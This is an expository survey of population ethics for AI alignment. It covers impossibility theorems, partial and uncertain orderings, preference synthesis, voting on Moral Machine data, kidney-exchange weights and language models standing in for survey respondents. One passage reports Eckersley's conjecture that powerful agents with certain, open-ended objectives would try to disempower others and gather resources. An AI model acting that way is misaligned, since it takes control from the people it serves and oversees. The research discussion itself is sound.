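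Would it then be better if all 2 million people lived at level 60? Total welfare would rise from 110 million to 120 million, the average from 55 to 60, and the inequality would disappear. A respondent who says yes must, by transitivity, rank 2 million people at 60 above 1 million at 100. The researcher then repeats both questions in the same proportions.

| Round | Population at the start | People added | After levelling |
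|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million at 100 | 1 million at 10 | 2 million at 60 |
| 2 | 2 million at 60 | 2 million at 6 | 4 million at 36 |
| 3 | 4 million at 36 | 4 million at 3.6 | 8 million at 21.6 |
| 4 | 8 million at 21.6 | 8 million at 2.2 | 16 million at 13 |
| 9 | 256 million at 1.7 | 256 million at 0.2 | 512 million at 1 |

After nine rounds, 512 million people live at about level 1, and the eighteen answers together imply that this is better than 1 million people at level 100. More rounds would bring the level as close to zero as you like, and the starting population could be any size, so the answers lead to the repugnant conclusion. A respondent who accepts all eighteen steps but still prefers the original million has contradicted themselves, even though none of their answers was a careless mistake.

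Many real respondents would refuse the addition in the first question. On average, Caviola and colleagues' participants preferred not to add people at 10 to a population at 100 when they saw the two populations side by side. But refusing the addition also has counterintuitive consequences.

### The sadistic conclusion

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2025) gives an example with ten people at level 10. Adding 100 people at level 1 lowers the average to 1.8, but adding one person at level −1 lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add one person whose life is not worth living than 100 people whose lives are, which is known as the sadistic conclusion.

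A positive critical level has the same result. If the critical level is 3, adding ten people at level 1 lowers the score by 20, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by only 8. In the nine-round survey, someone with this critical level accepts the first three additions and rejects the fourth, where the new people would live at level 2.2.

### Arrhenius's theorem

The trouble goes beyond these particular formulas. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considered every ranking that depends only on how many people there are and how well each one lives. He proved that any such ranking that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, restated the theorem informally for AI researchers (Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*). In plain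 words, the conditions are:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- If it is bad to add a group of people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger group who are worse off still.
- Some number of excellent lives is enough to make up for one person's life falling from barely worth living to slightly worse than that.

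The three conclusions are the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and what Arrhenius calls the very anti-egalitarian conclusion. The last is that for any population of equally happy people, there is a better one of the same size with less total welfare and more inequality.

A simpler theorem by Arrhenius, which Eckersley also describes, shows how such proofs work. It needs four populations:

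- A has 1 million people at 100.
- A+ has 1 million people at 101 and 299 million at 0.5.
- Y has 300 million people at 0.9.
- Z has 300 million people at 1.

Suppose that no population with lives barely worth living is better than A, so A is at least as good as Z. Adding worthwhile lives while making everyone else better off does not make things worse, so A+ is at least as good as A. A large enough group's gains can outweigh a well-off group's losses if everyone ends up equal. If 299 million is large enough, Y is at least as good as A+. Z is better than Y because it is the same size and everyone in it is better off. It follows that Z is better than A, which contradicts the supposition that A is at least as good as Z.

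This version is harder to resist than the nine-round survey because the original million people gain from the addition. Someone who holds the average view has to oppose a change that benefits everyone who already exists and creates only lives worth living.

Any utility function has to put A, A+, Y and Z in some order, and every order breaks at least one of the four conditions. This holds whether a programmer wrote the function by hand or a neural network learned it from a billion answers. Eckersley points out that the human supervisors' pairwise choices contain the conflict, so learning from them passes it on to the machine.

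### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley concludes that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single, certain utility function. He proposes two replacements.

One option is a partial ordering, in which the machine can rank one population above another, rank them as equally good, or leave them unranked. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two of the pairs in the circle unranked. For example, if it leaves only Z and A unranked, but ranks Z as better than Y, Y as at least as good as A+, and A+ as at least as good as A, then transitivity still makes Z better than A.

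His example of such an ordering is the philosopher John Broome's proposal that the critical level has no precise value. Suppose it lies between 0 and 3, and the machine ranks one population above another only if that population scores higher at every level in that range. In the nine-round survey, the machine would approve all the levellings and the first three additions, but reach no verdict on the other six additions or the final comparison. In that comparison, the 512 million people score 516 million points against the original population's 100 million at a critical level of 0, but about −1,020 million against 97 million at a critical level of 3.

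A machine still has to act when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he considers none of them ideal. Choosing freely between unranked options can also leave the machine with a worse outcome after several choices. For example, a machine might plan a settlement of a million people at level 2. It cannot rank this plan against creating nobody, so it may drop the plan. It also cannot rank creating nobody against a settlement of a million people at level 1, so it may then adopt that settlement, which is definitely worse than its original plan. To avoid this, the machine would have to remember the plans it had dropped.

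Eckersley's other replacement is an uncertain ordering, which gives a probability that one population is better than another. We can think of it as spreading belief over many complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. For a circle of n comparisons, at least one is 1/n or more.

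The more steps an argument has, the less a machine needs to doubt any one of them. The survey's eighteen steps and the judgement that the original population is better form a cycle of nineteen judgements, so a machine could be about 95 per cent confident in each. This is dangerous if the machine decides one pair at a time, because choosing the more probable answer each time would take it from 1 million people at 100 to 512 million at 1, and then back to the start.

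Under one of Eckersley's decision rules, the machine takes the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asks a person. When the machine compares only two populations at a time, their chances of being best are 95 per cent and 5 per cent, so it may never ask. When it compares all nineteen at once, each could have the same 1-in-19 chance, and it would ask. The safeguard therefore depends on showing the machine all the options together.

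Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents whose objectives are uncertain will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. Uncertainty between welfare functions may offer less protection than he hopes, because controlling more resources helps a machine raise welfare on the total view, the average view and a critical-level view.

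### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

A designer could instead adopt the total view and accept that it implies the repugnant conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, agreed that a theory of population ethics is not inadequate just because it implies this conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagreed about the reasons for their shared position.

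Some of them distrust the intuition because people struggle to grasp very large numbers, may imagine themselves as members of the populations they compare, and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the repugnant conclusion, or think that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning outside a particular context. A commenter in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online discussion of the statement, complained that the statement was mainly an appeal to the signatories' authority, but readers can judge the arguments it summarises regardless of who signed it.

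Parfit (2016) had already answered the point about large numbers. He argued that even if we cannot picture a trillion people, we can understand the belief that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than many very good ones. The point about barely worthwhile lives is harder to answer. Cowie argues in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?* that we lack a clear enough sense of what a minimally good life is like. If so, a respondent's answer about 512 million people at level 1 may mostly reflect what they imagined level 1 to be.

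Another reason in the statement is that theories that imply the repugnant conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice, since real populations cannot grow without limit. This is less reassuring when a machine is searching for the highest-scoring future it can bring about.

Zuber and colleagues also include the argument that rejecting the total view does not avoid repugnant verdicts. Suppose the 100 billion people who have already lived had an average welfare of 0. Adding 1 million people at welfare 100 raises the average to 0.001, while adding a billion people at welfare 1 raises it to about 0.01. Adding the billion is therefore better on the average view if past people are counted.

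*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) gives a further theorem aimed at people who accept the repugnant conclusion but reject the very repugnant conclusion, which says that a population of excellent lives can be worse than one that contains many people in agony and enough others with lives barely worth living. The total view implies the very repugnant conclusion as well. It ranks 10 million people at welfare −100 together with 1.2 billion at 1 above 1 million people at 100, because the totals are 200 million and 100 million. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, found an error in the proof but thinks that slightly stronger premises would repair it.

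### Looking for a better formula

The variable value view, which multiplies average welfare by a slowly growing function g of population size, matched many of Caviola and colleagues' results. If g has an upper limit, the view also avoids the repugnant conclusion as philosophers usually define it. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, tested what such views imply for realistic populations. They assumed that adding someone very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, does not make the world worse, and that people in the future will live better on average than people have so far. Under these assumptions, variable value views rank many crowded populations with lives barely worth living above smaller ones with excellent lives.

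A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose average welfare over all of history is twice the professor's. Adding one professor to N people lowers the average by a fraction 1/(2N), so g has to rise by at least the same fraction to compensate. It must therefore grow at least as fast as the square root of N. If this holds from 100 billion people up to a quadrillion, which is 10,000 times as many, g rises at least a hundredfold. A quadrillion people at just over 1 are then better than 100 billion at 100. The much flatter function that fitted the survey answers avoids this conclusion but counts the professor's existence as a loss.

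Sakamoto constructed a ranking that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. It treats everyone alike, never ranks an outcome lower because of a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one, and always ranks an outcome higher if someone gains and nobody loses. Each population's score has two parts. One rises with the sum of people's adjusted welfare but has an upper limit. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product of n people's welfare levels), which drops to zero if anyone's welfare is at or below zero.

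Ten people at level 10 have a geometric mean of 10. If one person at level 0 joins them, it falls to 0. If the part of the score based on the sum lies between 0 and 1, the score falls from at least 10 to at most 1, and no gain to the original ten can restore it. Sakamoto proves that no ranking avoids both conclusions if we require some gain to be large enough to compensate and keep mild conditions about equality and continuity. The proof does not assume completeness, so a partial ordering can avoid both conclusions only by leaving some of the required judgements open.

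### Vague boundaries

A tall tree is still tall after someone cuts a millimetre off the top. Repeating this step often enough seems to prove that a seedling is tall, which is an example of a sorites paradox. People conclude that "tall" has no sharp boundary, rather than that seedlings are tall.

Thomas argues that vagueness weakens several impossibility theorems. These theorems assume that enough extra people can always make up for a small loss of welfare, and they apply that assumption repeatedly until excellent lives have become barely worth living. If "better than" is vague, the assumption can fail somewhere along the way without failing at any definite point.

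To illustrate this, Thomas describes a ranking in which a life is very good if its welfare is above some level S and very bad if it is below −S. Populations are ranked by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, with total welfare breaking ties. In the nine-round survey, this ranking accepts every addition and rejects exactly one levelling. It rejects the levelling from 100 to 60 if S is 70, the one from 60 to 36 if S is 50, and the one from 36 to 21.6 if S is 30. If S is vague between 30 and 70, none of the levellings is definitely wrong, yet 1 million people at 100 are definitely better than 512 million at 1.

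The steps in this survey are larger than those in a sorites paradox, since each levelling takes 40 per cent from the better-off group. Thomas has a separate doubt about levelling in general, finding it unclear whether barely noticeable benefits to enough people could make up for losing all the real joy in the world.

Ranking very good lives above any number of lesser ones causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Compare a certainty of ten billion drab lives with a gamble that almost always produces one billion drab lives but has a tiny chance of producing an excellent world. If the excellent world is better than any number of drab lives, the gamble may seem better however small that chance is, which Thomas finds hard to believe. But if the certainty is better at some small enough chance, the excellent world's advantage is at most a finite multiple of the value of the extra drab lives.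 If each drab life adds the same value, enough of them will outweigh that advantage, and the repugnant conclusion returns. Machines constantly choose between risky options, so their designers cannot ignore this problem.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels conclude from such arguments that "better than" is not transitive. A respondent who accepts this can keep all nineteen judgements in the survey, but each of the nineteen populations is then worse than another on the list, so there is no best one for a machine to find.

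### Spreading belief over several theories

A machine could also give each moral theory a probability and rank populations by their expected score. Suppose it gives the average view a probability of 99 per cent and the total view 1 per cent, and measures total welfare in millions. One million people at level 100 score 100 on both views, so their expected score is 100. N million people at level 1 have an expected score of 0.01N + 0.99, which passes 100 when there are about 9.9 billion of them. The machine then chooses the larger population, even though the view it gives 99 per cent probability favours the smaller one. Measuring the total in different units changes how many people this takes, but some number is always enough, because adding people at level 1 raises the total without limit while the average stays at 1.

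The machine could instead decide by a vote among the theories, which philosophers call a moral parliament. If each theory's votes are proportional to its probability, the average view wins every vote in this example, and the machine accepts the sadistic conclusion. Eckersley discusses parliaments, weighted sums and more elaborate combinations, and argues that none escapes the impossibility results. If the combination produces a complete and transitive ranking, Arrhenius's theorem applies to that ranking too. Keeping the theories separate is still useful because the machine can then identify which decisions depend on the disagreement and ask for help with those.

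### What the choice of formula decides

Designers who fit a welfare function to survey answers choose between these outcomes whether or not they mean to. The table shows what four formulas imply without inequality aversion.

| Formula | First step it rejects in the survey | Repugnant conclusion | Sadistic conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | None | Yes | No |
| Average view | First addition | No | Yes |
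| Critical level of 3 | Fourth addition | No | Yes |
| Average welfare × square root of population | First addition | Yes | Yes |

The last row corresponds to a β of 0.5 and a τ of 0 in Allanson and Robson's formula. It implies both conclusions, even though it looks like a compromise between the average and total views. Adding 1 million people at level 1 to 1 million at level 100 lowers the score far more than adding one miserable person does, and slightly more than 10 billion people at level 1 score higher than 1 million at level 100.

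A researcher who fits a sum of individual utilities also assumes the conditions of Rusonik and Gilboa's proof, which rule out partial orderings and rankings like Thomas's before anyone answers a question. If the questionnaire has no "cannot compare" option, respondents who find two populations impossible to rank have to pick one anyway, so their answers would not show if a partial ordering were needed.

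The random error in the statistical model then hides the conflict. If a respondent sincerely gives all nineteen answers, the model treats at least one as a mistake, and which one depends partly on the mix of questions. A survey of mostly additions and levellings favours the total view, which fits eighteen of the nineteen answers. A survey that mostly compares small, happy populations with huge, drab ones favours the average view or a high critical level. Researchers can avoid letting the mix of questions decide by showing respondents the whole chain and asking which answer, if any, they would take back.

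## Combining conflicting answers into one objective

Some respondents will review their whole chain of answers and refuse to retract any of them. A machine that needs a single objective then has to weigh the conflicting answers against each other. The same task is harder when the answers come from many people.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to build a utility function for one person from their contradictory preferences. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are single comparisons inside a person's mental model with everything else held fixed, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it.

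A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what someone wants. Partial preferences avoid this problem because they are comparisons within a person's mental models, which are part of how the person thinks rather than what they do. Armstrong accepts that calling these comparisons the person's preferences is a normative assumption that the designer chooses to make.

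People have few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, but they can form new ones when asked. Armstrong calls a short question that makes a person judge an issue they had not considered before a one-step hypothetical. His examples in *One-step hypothetical preferences* are the trolley problem, the repugnant conclusion, and whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The question can be strange, but it must be brief, because a long description could persuade the person to adopt a view. It must also be the first such question in about a week, so that earlier questions don't influence the reaction.

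A machine would learn very little from one question a week, so Armstrong wants it to estimate how the person would react to a vast number of questions without asking most of them. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines finding out what someone would pay for a small violin. The hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and the word "handmade" also changes them. The machine could take the average, or it could work out whether the person endorses their fondness for handmade things. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, so it would have to estimate the remaining answers from how they value other objects.

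A reader doubted that later answers are the less reliable ones, since people's judgments usually improve with more thought. Caviola and colleagues' participants shifted towards populations with greater total welfare after reflection, so a machine that kept only their first reactions would learn a different welfare function from one that used their later answers.

Once the machine has the partial preferences, it groups similar ones and extends each group to cover every possible outcome. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The machine then puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, change the weights before the final sum. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes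 into bins. The robot has preferences about objects left on the conveyor belt, but its meta-preference that only the bins should matter is strong enough to cancel those preferences.

By default, Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, even if the person feels certain about them. His method would therefore include a person's answer about the repugnant conclusion but give it less weight.

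### An example with three answers

Some questions bring out several partial preferences at once. Armstrong's example is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them will die. His answer drew on the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the firefighters' acceptance of risk and their likely age. He would have a machine record these separately instead of treating his answer as one preference.

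The choice between 2 million people at welfare 10 and 5 million at welfare 5 is probably similar. Suppose a respondent thinks that, other things being equal, it is better if more people enjoy life (weight 5), if each person lives very well instead of fairly well (weight 4), and if the world is not crowded (weight 3). The first preference favours the larger world and the other two favour the smaller one, which has the greater total weight, 7 to 5.

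The respondent also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 3, that a dislike of crowds should not decide how many people get to live. If the machine subtracts this from the weight of the dislike, that weight drops to zero and the larger world scores 1 higher than the smaller one.

Meta-preferences can also concern the method itself. For example, Armstrong gives his robot a meta-preference for subtracting from each weight its standard deviation across different wordings of the question. If the first weight has a standard deviation of 2 and the others never vary, a robot that applies this rule in full will again prefer the smaller world.

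| Preference | World it favours | Original weight | After the first meta-preference | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people enjoy life | Larger | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Each person lives very well | Smaller | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The world is not crowded | Smaller | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Result** | | Smaller by 2 | Larger by 1 | Smaller by 1 |

The respondent's three answers about the worlds are the same throughout, so the result depends entirely on the weights, which Armstrong admits are difficult to define. A researcher could estimate them from person trade-offs or from how consistently people choose, but those methods often give different weights.

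### Objections to the synthesis

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum where Armstrong published the proposal, doubted that a machine could extend partial preferences to unfamiliar cases. He values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one, and he did not see how standard machine learning could determine this. He thought that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so a machine might have to learn to do the same. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but said the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the machine works out what a person's concepts refer to. Whichever step handles it, the problem must be solved before a welfare function can rank populations, because the ranking depends on what counts as a person.

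Another reader accepted the need for some formal synthesis but was not convinced that it should produce a utility function. Armstrong defends utility functions on practical grounds, arguing that they are easier to apply to new situations and that an agent that can modify itself is less likely to drift away from one. He would rather start with an adequate utility function than let inconsistent preferences drift until they settle. The drawback is that a utility function ranks every pair of populations, including those that a partial ordering would leave unranked.

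The commenter Avturchin asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to just to be consistent. Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expected answers to novel questions to contradict each other more than answers to ordinary ones, but he did not expect them to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. He was not worried about later rationalisation because the machine would not actually ask most of the questions. But the machine can only check its estimates by asking some of them, and answering those could create preferences, as Avturchin suggested.

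*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts, whereas image recognition improved when bigger models and more computing power replaced such parts. It adds that people often give advice on how to reason about their preferences that would be disastrous for a machine to follow. In the example above, one meta-preference reversed the result. A commenter on the toy model argued that people answering surveys struggle to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and don't notice, so a machine would have to learn about this error from other evidence. Caviola and colleagues' participants, who barely distinguished mild suffering from extreme suffering, may have had this difficulty.

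Armstrong put the chance that his approach would lead to a safe AI at 10 per cent or slightly higher, and was far more confident that some of the ideas would help other methods.

### Why utilities can't simply be added

A utility function built this way will be selfish or bigoted if the person is. Armstrong's *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers populations with different values. It begins with the obvious approach of weighting each person's utilities by intensity and adding them. One problem is that many people have preferences about how others live, such as wanting them to adopt a religion. Armstrong has suggested removing preferences for other people to be worse off before adding the rest.

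Economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem seems to support adding people's utilities. If every person and the machine satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because an impartial judge would imagine having an equal chance of being each person. But equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities have a common unit, which can't be determined from people's choices.

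A designer could put people's preferences on a common scale by scoring each person's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0. But the result then depends on which options are listed. Suppose one respondent holds the total view, another holds the average view, and a machine adds their scores for the two worlds.

| Third world on the list | Total-view scores (smaller, larger) | Average-view scores (smaller, larger) | Winner |
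|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Tie |
| 1 million people at welfare 0 | 0.80, 1 | 1, 0.50 | Smaller, by 1.80 to 1.50 |
| 100,000 people at welfare −90 | 0.85, 1 | 1, 0.95 | Larger, by 1.95 to 1.85 |

Neither respondent would ever choose the third world, but whoever adds it to the list can decide which of the other two wins.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), accepts that comparisons between people may be possible. If one person finds a mask inconvenient and another will become severely ill unless the first wears it, the second person's preference should intuitively count for more, but this is a moral judgement that utility theory can't supply.

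### Voting with Moral Machine answers

Voting seems to avoid the problem because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a voting system built from answers given on the website Moral Machine. In each session, visitors saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to sacrifice one group of people or animals to spare another. The data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

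The system describes each outcome with 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, from pregnant women to dogs. For each person, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a random utility model with normally distributed errors, in which the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. They then averaged the weights over all 1.3 million people. In a new dilemma, the system picks the option with the highest utility under the averaged weights.

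They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in a population of voters who all have the average weights but make random errors. The option with the highest utility will win, or tie for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. One such rule is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

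With these imaginary voters, the Borda count winner also stays the same when losing options drop out. This is not true of real voters in general. If half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v, the Borda count picks x. If u and v drop out, it picks y.

The theorem applies to the imaginary voters, not the real ones. Averaging the weights still amounts to adding up people's utilities, with each person's utilities measured in units of their random error, so people who answer more consistently have more influence. Suppose one person would choose option A 98 per cent of the time, and three others would each choose option B 69 per cent of the time. In the model, the first person has a utility gap of 2 in favour of A, and the others each have a gap of 0.5 in favour of B. A therefore wins by 2 to 1.5, although B would get about 52 per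 cent of the four people's votes.

Such conflicts were rare. On 3,000 test dilemmas, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choice with a Borda count of rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

This shows that averaging lost little information, but not that the individual models were accurate. They were probably poor, because each had 23 weights to estimate from about 14 answers. In a simulation with only ten features, decisions based on the fitted models matched those based on the voters' true values 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out across people, though shared errors would remain.

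Because the formula makes utility a weighted sum, it also treats ten deaths as always ten times as bad as one death of the same type, whatever the voters think. Allanson and Robson's formula allows other views, but averaging its parameters can produce a view that no respondent holds. If one respondent has a β of 1 (the total view) and another has a β of 0 (the average view), the average is 0.5, which implies both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that more complex formulas would need new methods of fitting and combining.

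*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that adding up preferences does not make the result ethical. The system would build the voters' biases into cars. Designers could leave out features such as race, but that is itself an ethical choice. The result would then neither describe the culture accurately nor rest on an ethical principle. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions the related practice of using such dilemmas to benchmark whether a machine's decisions are moral.

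Later projects collected better data or used it more efficiently. Noothigattu and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2018) predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. Lee and colleagues applied the voting method to food donations in Pittsburgh. Their voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a charity, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The fitted models predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

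### Weights for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used surveys from 2016 and 2017 to break such ties.

They first asked 100 people which features of patients should and should not count. Age was the most popular feature, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Then 289 other people compared every pair from a set of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy.

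Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 choices and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, written so that each patient has a positive score p and the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The young, healthy light drinker scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with skin cancer scored 0.003. Pooling the answers treats disagreement as error. If a patient wins 70 per cent of the choices, the model produces the same scores whether 30 per cent of people firmly disagree or everyone is unsure.

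Noothigattu and colleagues criticised the use of these scores as measures of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but it doesn't follow that saving them is nine times as valuable. If the scores did measure benefit, saving one patient of the most popular type would be as good as saving about 361 of the least popular. Freedman and colleagues gave a similar warning. They had not asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients, so their algorithm always finds the largest possible number of transplants first and uses the scores only to choose between sets of that size.

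In 20 simulations of five years each, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients of the highest-scoring type found one nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, hardly changed the results. Only the order matters much for breaking ties, but a machine that compares populations of different sizes also needs a measure of how much more one outcome is worth than another.

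Freedman and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and advised against applying the weights to a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors and surgeons to help set any weights used in practice. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used data from the same research group at Duke University to account for differences between respondents. Later work, including *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, examined whether each person's answers stay the same over time.

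### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a machine's objective should be to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's. They argue that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, revise them over time and sometimes can't compare their options. Survey answers also mix different kinds of judgement. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but adding up those answers would not show whether the chatbot is acceptable once legal and moral considerations are included. It might be better to give copyright holders a veto.

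Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and may refuse a request to harm others. The researchers argue that much chatbot training already works like this, because the people who compare responses judge whether the responses are helpful or harmless, not which ones they personally want. They accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

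Ranking whole populations is far from a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose building a single powerful machine to maximise everyone's combined preferences. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial, and that the machine would risk concentrating immense power.

This is a strong argument against making a fitted welfare function a machine's final goal, but a much weaker one against asking people about populations. A system that advises a government on climate policy has to compare futures with different numbers of people. A suitable norm might require it to show how the total and average views rank the options, then leave the decision to the government. Whoever writes that norm needs to know which views people hold. People who disagree about populations may also disagree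 about the norm, so negotiation still needs some way to settle conflicts.

In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) largely extends the critique, arguing that relying on preferences is inadequate without discussing what they are supposed to represent. In a hospital, for instance, nurses may focus on holistic care and doctors on accurate diagnosis, and pooling their answers could hide the difference. Li also draws on Edelman and colleagues (2025), who distinguish thin values, which come with little or no justification, from thick values, which include reasons for treating them as norms. A population survey could apply this distinction by recording people's reasons for their choices. If a respondent picks the smaller world because they imagine the larger one as crowded, a researcher can check whether they change their answer when told there is plenty of room.

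Li also points out that asking communities to define the norms themselves puts the work on them. The quality of the result may depend on whether they have the institutions to support that work, so the process could make existing inequalities worse. Population questions add a problem that better institutions can't solve, which is that the possible people whose existence is at stake can't negotiate or answer a survey.

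## Putting the same questions to language models

A language model can answer millions of population questions, far more than the few dozen a person might answer before losing patience. Some researchers use models as substitutes for human respondents, which is useful only if the models answer as those people would have. Others want to measure a model's own preferences, because a system that advises or acts for people may apply its own ranking of whose lives matter most.

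### A model in place of the respondents

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, as a substitute for human respondents. They used 28 short life stories about fictional people, including a folk musician from Tennessee who toured with her brothers. Respondents read two stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied five details: the person's age at death (from 60 to 90), household income, year of birth, whether the story mentioned hardship at work, and whether it mentioned good health.

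In the human survey, 2,907 Americans made 29,748 choices, and the results were weighted to match the adult population. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs of stories and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to reply with a single letter, and in another it could reason first. They collected its answers before the human results were published, so it could not have memorised those results.

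GPT-5.4's answers predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who read the same pair of stories agreed 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 68 per cent when it reasoned first.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that people follow a fixed preference for a share s of their choices and guess the rest. The correlation between someone's two answers is then s². The measured correlation was 0.49, so s is 0.70, and people guess 30 per cent of the time.

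People also disagree. With the guesses removed, on average 80 per cent of people prefer one life in a pair and 20 per cent prefer the other. Given this guessing and disagreement, even a model that always predicted the majority's preference correctly would have a correlation of only 0.38 with one person's choices. GPT-5.4's direct answers had a correlation of 0.33, or 86 per cent of that maximum, and its reasoned answers reached 92 per cent. The margins of error are wide, and neither figure differs significantly from 100 per cent.

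The model's valuations of whole lives were also close to people's. The researchers estimated how much income would make up for living one story instead of another, leaving aside the details they had varied. When they plotted the model's direct valuations of the 28 stories against people's, the slope was 1.00, and the human valuations explained 84 per cent of the variation in the model's.

### Where its trade-offs differ from people's

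GPT-5.4 valued a longer life more highly than people did. In its direct answers, age at death had 1.84 times as much influence as in people's answers, and income had 1.27 times as much. Relative to income, the model therefore valued longevity about 44 per cent more than people did, though this difference could be due to chance. With reasoning, the difference was 126 per cent, too large to put down to chance.

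Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing the trade-off behind them. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model focus on the most striking features of a story, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition. Across the OpenAI models they tested, those that predicted choices well did not always reproduce the trade-off accurately.

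| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value placed on longevity, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 72% lower |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 51% lower |
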